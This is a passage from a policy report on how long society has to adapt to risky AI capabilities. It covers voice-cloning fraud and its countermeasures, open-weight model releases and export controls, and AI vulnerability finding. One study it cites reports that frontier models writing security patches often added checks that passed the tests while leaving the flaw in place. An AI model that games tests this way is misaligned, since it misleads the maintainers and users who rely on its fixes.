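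In the same announcement, OpenAI called for adaptation. It wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and it encouraged policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive audio, and better ways to trace a recording's origin. It said people needed to understand where the technology was heading whether or not OpenAI released its own model.

OpenAI never opened Voice Engine to the public. A year later its developer customers still could not clone a voice, and The Decoder judged that the newer GPT-4o had replaced the model. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described a successor, Custom Voices, which OpenAI limited to "eligible customers". Access is still limited, and according to OpenAI's developer documentation from autumn 2026, a customer who wants to clone a voice must first go through the sales team. The speaker then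 reads a fixed consent sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages, and a second recording in the same voice serves as the sample. An organisation can make at most 20 of these voices. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, which copies nobody's voice as long as the developer follows the rule against describing a real person.

In January 2027 OpenAI will shut down tts-1, the speech model it launched for developers in November 2023, but the limits on cloning written for that model will remain.

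### How long the buffer lasted

Other developers had good cloning models while Voice Engine was still secret. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio, but did not release it. That same month the start-up ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were posting fake recordings of celebrities making racist and violent remarks.

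Open models were close behind. James Betker, a programmer working alone, released the model Tortoise in 2022, before Voice Engine existed. It imitated a speaker from a few short clips but could take minutes to produce a sentence. In November 2023 the German start-up Coqui released XTTS-v2, which needs about six seconds of speech and runs much faster. Two months later Coqui announced that it was closing, but the model's weights stayed online.

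Whether XTTS-v2 matched Voice Engine is partly a matter of judgement, because OpenAI never opened Voice Engine to public testing. By a stricter standard, the first open equivalent would be VibeVoice, a Microsoft model from August 2025. The table gives the length of the adaptation buffer for each choice of start and end.

| Start of the buffer | To ElevenLabs' public service (January 2023) | To XTTS-v2 (November 2023) | To VibeVoice (August 2025) |
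|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI develops Voice Engine (late 2022) | 1 to 3 months | about 12 months | about 33 months |
| Microsoft publishes VALL-E (January 2023) | none | 10 months | 31 months |
| OpenAI previews Voice Engine (March 2024) | already over by 14 months | already over by 4 months | 17 months |

For open models, the most defensible estimate of the buffer is ten months, the time from a public demonstration to the first convenient download. But fraudsters did not need to wait for open models, because a cheap commercial service would do. Measured by when such a service became available, the public had no buffer, and OpenAI's advice to banks came 14 months late.

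Banks could have learned from an earlier case. In 2019, more than three years before ElevenLabs opened its service, criminals imitated the voice of a parent company's chief executive and got its British energy subsidiary to transfer $243,000. Sun and colleagues count this as a case of AI-based voice cloning.

By withholding voice cloning from ChatGPT, the most widely used AI product, OpenAI kept it from people who might have misused it on impulse, but did little to stop those who planned to misuse it.

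### VibeVoice

Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice shows what a developer can still do after publishing a voice-cloning model. VibeVoice generates long conversations between up to four speakers, whose voices it can copy from samples. It represents each second of speech in only 7.5 steps, so 90 minutes takes 40,500 steps. That fits within the 64,000 units of text and sound that the smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, can process at once. The larger version has about seven billion parameters.

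Microsoft released its speech generator VibeVoice on August 25, 2025. On September 5, it posted a notice that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code, but it did not say what those uses were (Microsoft, 2025). In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in someone else's copy of the project, Microsoft said it had disabled the whole project until it was confident that such uses were no longer possible.

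Microsoft deleted the project page and the seven-billion-parameter model on September 4, ten days after the release, according to a notice on the Python software index, PyPI (2025), but outsiders had already made copies. The person who posted the notice had a copy of the code from about two days earlier and backups of the models. Within two days, brenth82 (2025) promised in *ViPodspeak*, another copy, to add code for training the model further, which would give users more than Microsoft had offered. A version of the withdrawn model, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, was still available in August 2026.

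In July 2026, Microsoft's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, still listed the weights of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, with about 35,000 downloads. The removal therefore made the code and the larger model slightly harder to find for people who relied on official pages, but had no effect on anyone willing to search.

The company changed its approach in the next version, a small real-time model released that December. It supplied the voices in a pre-processed form to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked users who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. This restriction is likely to work better than withdrawal because it is added during development, before anyone has a copy. A skilled user may still be able to work out how to make new voices in the same format.

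### What listeners can hear

The spread of voice cloning would matter less if people could recognise a clone by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested this with 604 listeners and recordings of 220 American speakers. They cloned each speaker's voice from two short recordings with ElevenLabs' instant service.

In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They weren't told that some of the voices might be artificial. The typical listener judged a real clip and a clone of the same speaker to be one person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. The listeners could therefore tell voices apart, but they still usually mistook a clone for the real speaker.

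In the other experiment, 300 people heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike most victims of fraudulent calls, these listeners knew that some of the clips were fake and had heard examples of both kinds. They also judged a third of the real voices to be AI-generated, so telling the public to listen carefully would lead some people to hang up on real relatives.

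Unlike people who receive a real scam call, the listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers, and they heard clips that averaged about five seconds. Longer clips were easier to classify, and a mother who listens to her son's cloned voice for several minutes may notice something wrong. But a poor phone line and a frightening story would make the fake harder to detect. Training doesn't seem to help much. Sun and colleagues report that showing people examples of deepfakes beforehand improved their accuracy only slightly, and that a short course on telltale sounds helped students mainly with clips they had been unsure about.

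### What the FBI's figures can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau's yearly count of online crime, was the first to include a section on AI. It recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*), or about 4% of all reported losses.

Most of that money had little to do with cloned voices. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau attributed just over $5 million to calls in which criminals used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress, and about $30 million to business frauds that used AI-written emails or cloned voices. Even if all of that roughly $35 million involved cloned voices, it would be about 4% of the AI total and less than 0.2% of all reported losses.

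These figures could be far too low. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, they cover complaints that "contained references to" AI, so they leave out victims who didn't suspect AI or didn't mention it. Someone fooled by a good clone may never learn that it was one, and the listening study suggests that this is common. The FBI says the count may be too low. Conversely, some victims may blame AI for an ordinary impostor, since callers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning. Because 2025 was the first year of counting, the figures can't show whether this kind of fraud is growing.

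### The Fideuram fraud

One Italian scam in February 2026 cost more than three times as much as all the AI-linked business frauds in the FBI's 2025 count combined. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) bases its account on two people familiar with the matter, and Intesa has declined to comment.

Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Molesini then received a call, apparently from a senior partner at a prominent law firm, confirming the instruction. The callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini told the finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong, and the bank sent €95 million.

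Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered about €53 million. About €36 million passed through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency and is still missing. Neither figure accounts for the remaining €6 million or so. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and Reuters' sources said that no Fideuram executive was under investigation.

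The fraudsters called in the cloned voice of a respected lawyer to make the transfer request seem genuine. A message from the boss asking for an urgent transfer is a well-known trick, and the lawyer's call looked like the independent confirmation a careful person would want.

### Call-backs, second approvers and verified calls

A call-back rule would probably have exposed the fraud. It requires anyone who receives a request for money to contact the supposed sender on a number already on file, not through a call or number that came with the request. This works however good the clone is, because the attacker would have to take over the real person's phone too. A private question can also expose a fake caller. In 2024 a Ferrari executive, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive, asked which book he had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

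A second approver helps only if the fraudster has not chosen that person. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but was reassured by a video call with several colleagues. All of them were fake, and the firm lost about $25 million. At Fideuram the instruction came from the chairman, whom staff would find hardest to question. A dual-approval rule therefore has to apply to the most senior people too, and the second approver must check the request through a separate channel.

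There is little evidence on how well these rules work. Banks and police have recommended call-backs against business email fraud for about a decade, but IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, still recorded $3 billion in such losses for 2025, close to the $2.9 billion of 2023. Cheap voice cloning has not visibly increased that total. The advice has not reduced it either, which may mean that companies don't follow it or that the fraud would have grown without it.

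Banks have been slow to give up voice authentication. These systems usually compare a numerical summary of the caller's voice with a stored one, and cloning models are built to reproduce much the same features. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice and his date of birth. In November 2024, eight months after OpenAI's appeal, a BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint before moving large sums. The adaptation lead time was therefore at least 29 months from Cox's demonstration, even though the change requires no new invention, since banks can already ask customers to approve a payment in an app.

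Caller verification checks where a call comes from and ignores how it sounds. Since 2021 large American phone companies have had to digitally sign calls to vouch for the calling number. In January 2024 thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had signed them at the highest level of confidence although the number displayed was unrelated to the caller. Barrington and colleagues report that Lingo was fined $1 million and Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million.

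Some banks offer a simpler check. Since 2023, customers of the British bank Monzo have been able to check in its app whether the bank is really calling them. Customers who do so can detect even a perfect imitation of a bank employee, but the app can't help with a call from someone posing as a grandchild. Phone-number signatures also have limits, and would not have covered the WhatsApp message in the Fideuram case.

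Watermarks are little help during a phone call. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that audio from its newest voice models carries a hidden marker, which a public tool can detect. Investigators and newsrooms can use the tool to identify recordings that came from OpenAI, but someone on the phone has to decide whether to trust the caller before anyone can run a check.

### Reimbursement in Britain

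Since October 7, 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the customer makes the payment willingly. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank normally has five working days to pay. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable to the fraud.

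The rule applies however the victim was deceived, so it covers cloned voices without naming them and will cover whatever replaces them. It is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms because it acts after the fraud has succeeded. It also charges the receiving bank half, which gives banks a reason to find and close the accounts criminals use to collect money and so makes later frauds harder.

The results are good for victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, found that they got back 86% of eligible losses in the first three months, and the share stayed close to that through the middle of 2025. In 2023, under a voluntary code, the largest banks returned about two-thirds. In 2022, the share ranged from about a tenth to nine-tenths depending on the bank.

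The effect on fraud itself is much less clear. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses to this kind of fraud fell by 2% in 2024, to about £451 million, and the number of cases fell by a fifth. But the rule was in force for only the last three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, losses rose by 12% compared with the same period in 2024, mostly because of investment scams. A refund scheme can reliably refund victims while criminals steal as much as ever, with banks, and through them all their customers, covering the loss. The published figures also don't show how many of the frauds involved a cloned voice.

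The scheme excludes payments abroad and all but the smallest businesses. Both exclusions would have applied to Fideuram, so a company facing that kind of attack still depends on its own procedures and on how fast the banks and police can freeze the money.

### Whether consent checks still help

Commercial cloning services can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six popular services lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings, and ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

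The two stricter services also had gaps. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers could play an old one from a computer instead. Descript asked the speaker to read a consent statement aloud, which NBC Miami called somewhat effective because it is hard to fake without first cloning the voice elsewhere. That was easy, since four other services required only a ticked box. OpenAI's fixed sentences have the same weakness in principle, because they are public and a clone could read them. Having to go through OpenAI's sales team is probably the greater obstacle.

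A determined criminal can avoid all these checks by downloading an open model. Claburn reported in The Register that the study's author accepted that open-source tools complicate matters but thought company safeguards were still worth having. That seems right, because much misuse is casual. The man who made the fake Biden recording was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which charged as little as $5 a month. People who want to harass someone they know, like many who make sexual deepfakes, may give up if an easy-to-use website refuses. A hosted service can also close an account and give its records to investigators, which nobody can do with a model on a private computer. Consumer Reports argued that services with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law, so enforcement might not need a new law.

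The checks take most users only a few seconds, but they can shut out people who need the technology most. OpenAI's system rejects any recording that departs from the consent sentence. A patient who has lost fluent speech, like the one whose voice the doctors restored from a school video, might be unable to read that sentence aloud. These patients would need another way to show consent, such as confirmation from a doctor.

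## Language models with downloadable weights

Microsoft could not recall VibeVoice because other people already had copies, and every developer that publishes a language model's weights faces the same limit. Since 2019, developers have tried releasing models in stages, giving them only to approved researchers, and taking them down after publication. The US government has considered restricting open weights several times but has so far mostly left them unrestricted.

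### GPT-2's nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and OpenAI at first published only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the largest in November.

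*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI staff monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but those people showed little technical skill, and the discussion seemed to follow press coverage and had declined by mid-May. Nobody appeared to be sharing malicious code or misusing the model on a large scale. The monitoring could not have caught a careful criminal group or a state, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

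Researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside groups that worked with OpenAI, showed people the most readable of the news stories GPT-2 had written. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. By this measure, holding back the largest version after August gave people very little protection.

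A simple detector distinguished GPT-2's writing from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI trained a stronger detector, which reached about 95% on the largest version's text, and published its code even though spammers could use it to test their output. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models grew, and they advised websites to rely more on other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

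The delay therefore produced some adaptation, though nobody can show that it prevented any harm. Smaller versions were public throughout without visible misuse, which suggests that amateurs were never much of a threat. The restriction also lost its effect early, because students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version before OpenAI released its largest one. A student in Munich rebuilt it too, but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. By November, OpenAI accepted that it could not stop motivated people from replicating its results.

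### Llama and WizardLM 2

Solaiman (2023) estimates in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, which left little time for such research.

When Meta released Llama, its family of language models, in early 2023, it instead limited access to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. The weights still leaked after about a week, and US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode as evidence that developers can hardly enforce limits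 on who may download weights.

A developer who shares a model's weights with many approved researchers is likely to lose control of them, even if each researcher is unlikely to leak. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of passing on a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one researcher in a thousand would leak, a developer who approves 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of a leak. Vetting works much better when people use the model through the developer's own service, because the developer can close their accounts. In July 2023 Meta licensed Llama 2, the next version of its model, for commercial use.

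In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, which they described as among the most powerful open language models. They deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft requires before release. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft acted much faster than it later did with VibeVoice, but the result was the same. Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but if a model is tested only after publication, the results can inform people about it without protecting them from it.

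### The marginal risk test

These episodes show how hard it is to undo a release, but not whether a given release does harm. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to find out, because they thought people on each side of the argument were making different comparisons. The quantity that matters, they argue, is marginal risk, the extra harm that open models make possible beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. Their test has six steps. Here it is with spear phishing as the misuse:

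1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are low-skilled criminals who plan a fraud and leave a language model to write the personalised emails.
2. Establish how much harm happens without open models. Criminals wrote such emails by hand for years. The roughly $3 billion a year that the FBI records in losses to business email fraud gives an idea of the scale, although it covers more than spear phishing.
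3. Establish how well existing defences work. Email services filter suspicious messages, and operating systems warn about unsafe files, whether a person or a machine wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm. An analyst would need to find that their emails get past the filters more often, or fool more people, than emails from a closed model or a human fraudster.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any increase. They might train better filters, possibly with the same models.
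6. State the assumptions. The most important one here is that writing the email is a costly part of the crime. If it was already cheap, making it cheaper changes little.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess a 2023 paper by Hazell on phishing with language models. They found that Hazell clearly identified the threat and partly described the existing risk and possible new defences, but did not analyse how well current protections work or show that open models can get around them. Six of the seven misuse studies they assessed were incomplete. They concluded that the studies could not establish an increase in risk on their own, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

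Open-weight models probably add little risk over closed models when a criminal wants a single spear-phishing email. A closed model's developer can train it to refuse, but a good phishing email looks like an ordinary work email, so a criminal can usually ask for one without mentioning fraud. Open weights matter more to someone who sends thousands, because no developer can see the pattern and close the account. Reported losses barely rose between 2023 and 2025, while open models improved greatly. This is weak evidence that open models added little risk, since better filters could have hidden an increase in attacks.

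The risk that open models add varies a good deal between misuses. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but a considerable amount to the risk from faked sexual images.

They also note that their test can't account for harms that nobody has thought of yet, and that it doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to anyone else.

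Developers can also miss growing risk when they apply the test one release at a time. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the models before it, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. An analyst can avoid this by comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year as well as with its immediate predecessor.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 report

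President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to advise on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the task and received 332 public comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate.

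NTIA adopted a version of the marginal risk test with three conditions. A risk counts only if it is larger for models with public weights than for closed ones, and larger for big general-purpose models than for smaller models or other technology such as search engines. It must also exceed the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA included the last condition because nobody can "un-release" a model, so a restriction works best on models that developers haven't published yet. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

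It recommended three steps:

- Collect evidence. The government should encourage audits of the most capable models, closed ones included, and compel them where appropriate. It should also fund research and develop a set of risk indicators and thresholds.
- Evaluate the evidence. Officials should measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and keep enough technical experts to judge what the results mean.
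- Act on the evaluation, by restricting access to models or by other means.

Most research tests models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only after its release. NTIA hoped to avoid this problem by studying closed models, whose abilities it treated as a good indicator of what open models would be able to do later. If a closed model turns out to help people build weapons, the government has until open models catch up to decide what to do.

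The weakness of this plan is that it is slow. NTIA took nine months to write its report, and the best open models now catch up with a public closed model in two or three months. Officials would have to agree on a threshold, and on what to do when a model crosses it, well before any model does. NTIA left the thresholds for later work. It also noted that its definition excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although better training was already letting small models match older large ones.

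President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, but CAISI still does part of the monitoring by testing prominent open models such as GLM-5.2.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much more restrictive policy, the AI diffusion rule. The rule expanded controls on exports of advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

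The rule did not apply to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. A company might have needed a licence to move its best model to a private data centre abroad, but it would not have needed one to publish the same model online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download it.

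The exclusion is understandable. American export rules have long exempted most published technology, and the companies with the strongest models were keeping them closed for commercial reasons. The control would have made it harder for those models to reach foreign states through transfers, without burdening open developers. But its usefulness depended on the best closed models staying ahead of the best open ones, because restricting a closed model's weights achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model.

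In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, BIS announced that its officers would not enforce it. BIS also said it would publish a formal notice of the withdrawal and write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through a directive to that company alone.

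### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and the best American one about six months behind. Both figures come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag on date *t* is then

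lag(*t*) = *t* − T(*s*)

where *s* is the open model's score and T(*s*) is the day a closed model first reached it.

The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so Kimi was 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was already 177 days behind two days after its release. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

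The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then drops, so a figure for one date can mislead. It also leaves out several things that matter for policy:

- Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. The time between a capability's first appearance in a laboratory and its arrival in an open model is then longer than the lag.
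- Open models do worse on tests that outsiders can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Training on the public questions may explain the difference.
- A lag in days does not measure a difference in ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its own index in 2026, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
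- An overall score can hide a dangerous skill. A model may be three months behind in general and much closer, or much further away, on the one task an attacker cares about, which is why the UK's AISI measures cyber tasks separately.

The choice of scale also matters, because a test that separated models well in 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore scores models against the best result of their era. On its scale, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024. Open models caught up unevenly, because closed developers kept releasing better models before open ones had matched the previous ones.

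The most important comparison for American policy is between the two open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is better than Ergo and anyone can download it, so criminals would lose nothing if American companies stopped publishing weights. Legitimate users who want to run a model themselves would have one more reason to choose a Chinese one. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They also can't determine which models people can download when the best ones come from another country.

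### China's draft export controls

China has more influence over the lag. If its developers stopped publishing weights, the public would get the next levels of capability from American open models. By Raschka's figures, those models are 84 days further behind, so the wait would nearly double.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for exporters of other open-source technology. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely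 exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Exempting models that are already public gives up nothing, because Beijing could not recall them anyway. The rules for new open releases matter more. The American diffusion rule did not cover them, whereas the Chinese draft seems to require an easily obtained licence for at least some of them. That changes nothing for the rest of the world if officials approve every application, but if they start refusing, they could hold back the successors of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

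Chinese developers have a commercial reason to keep releasing weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment. Developers give the weights away, sell related products and services, and make customers dependent.

### What governments and companies can still restrict

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Restrictions can't stop someone who already has a copy and a suitable computer from running the model. But most people don't have a suitable computer, and restrictions could still limit access to that hardware and to future models.

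Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where someone can run an open model: their own machine, chips rented from a general cloud company, or a dedicated hosting service that runs the model and sells access to it. The original developer sees none of this use by default. A dedicated host knows which models its customers are using, so it can refuse to offer a dangerous one, filter requests and ban customers who abuse it.

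| Where a restriction can act | Who can act | What it can achieve | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Makes a model, or a version with its safeguards removed, harder to find | Copies people already have; file-sharing networks |
| Hosting services | Firms that run open models for customers | Refuses dangerous models and bans abusive customers | Hosts in other countries; private machines |
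| General cloud services | Companies that rent out chips | Checks customers' identity and cuts off known criminals | Misuse the company can't see, since it may not know which model is running |
| Chips | Governments, through export controls | Limits how many copies someone can run at once | Small clusters |
| Future releases | Developers and their governments | Testing, delay or removal of a capability before publication | Models already public; foreign developers |

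Download sites are the weakest place to restrict access to these models. The French company Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Anyone with a copy of a model that a download site has deleted can share it the same way.

Hosting is a better place to act because large models need more memory than ordinary computers have. Kapoor and colleagues quote a price of $1.80 an hour in early 2024 to rent one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model, the size of the leading open ones, would fit on thirteen such chips, which would rent for about $23 an hour. Few criminals would buy that equipment, but many could afford to rent it for an afternoon, and the supplier they rent from can be regulated. Smaller and compressed models run on ordinary computers, so there is no supplier to regulate.

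Popular models also need companies with enough computing capacity to run them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. The model can then reach far more users than Moonshot could serve, but much of that use goes through businesses that regulators can identify.

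Even some opponents of export controls accept this approach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon controls that miss their aims, and that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. But many hospitals and banks choose open models because they don't want another company to read their data, and a rule requiring every host to inspect every request would remove much of that advantage. Hosts could protect more of their customers' privacy by inspecting only accounts that other evidence makes suspicious, but they would miss more misuse.

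Chip controls can't stop someone from running a model on a few chips in a basement, as Toner argued, but they make it harder to run ten thousand copies that attack different targets at the same time. They also slow the training of the next open model, though it is unclear by how much. After years of American chip controls, the best Chinese open models were still only two to three months behind at launch in 2026, but they might have been closer without the controls.

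Restrictions can do the most for models that have not yet been released. A developer can finish its tests before publishing, as Microsoft failed to do with WizardLM 2, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. A government can require either. The White House finalised a voluntary review of frontier models in August 2026, but it leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies they were considering whether to include them. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because review before release is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. A writer at Tech Policy Press takes a similar view, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

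A compulsory review would probably end up in court, as the encryption licences did. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. One such protection is a firm deadline for the decision, which the judges in the Bernstein case found missing from the encryption licences. A deadline would suit model weights too, because a review that took longer than the lag would hold back an American model while people downloaded its foreign equivalent.

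## AI models that find software vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of organisations that make or protect widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in programs that let attackers in. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally good models within about a year, and wanted its partners to fix what they could first. Anthropic also published a running count of the flaws it found in open-source software, so outsiders can partly check how defenders used the delay.

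### Why repairs lag behind discovery

When a model reports a suspected flaw, someone has to triage it, which means reproducing it to see whether it is real, judging how serious it is and checking whether a fix already exists. The program's maintainers then write a correction, called a patch, test it and release it, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. People still do most of this work, and the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change, are often volunteers.

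AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities far more than the later steps of fixing them. The best models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Testing a patch has not become much quicker, and skipping it is dangerous. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

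Models can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varying instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else about the program. Few patches passed. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the results are weak evidence about routine ones, but complex flaws in important software most need quick repair.

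A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that a downloadable model could use fixes to the Firefox browser to attack it before the fixes reached users. According to figures cited by Aspen Digital, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack is under a day. Meanwhile, the median time organisations take to repair flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use has risen from 32 days to 43. A burst of discoveries can therefore make computers less safe for a while, even if it eventually makes software safer.

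### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access

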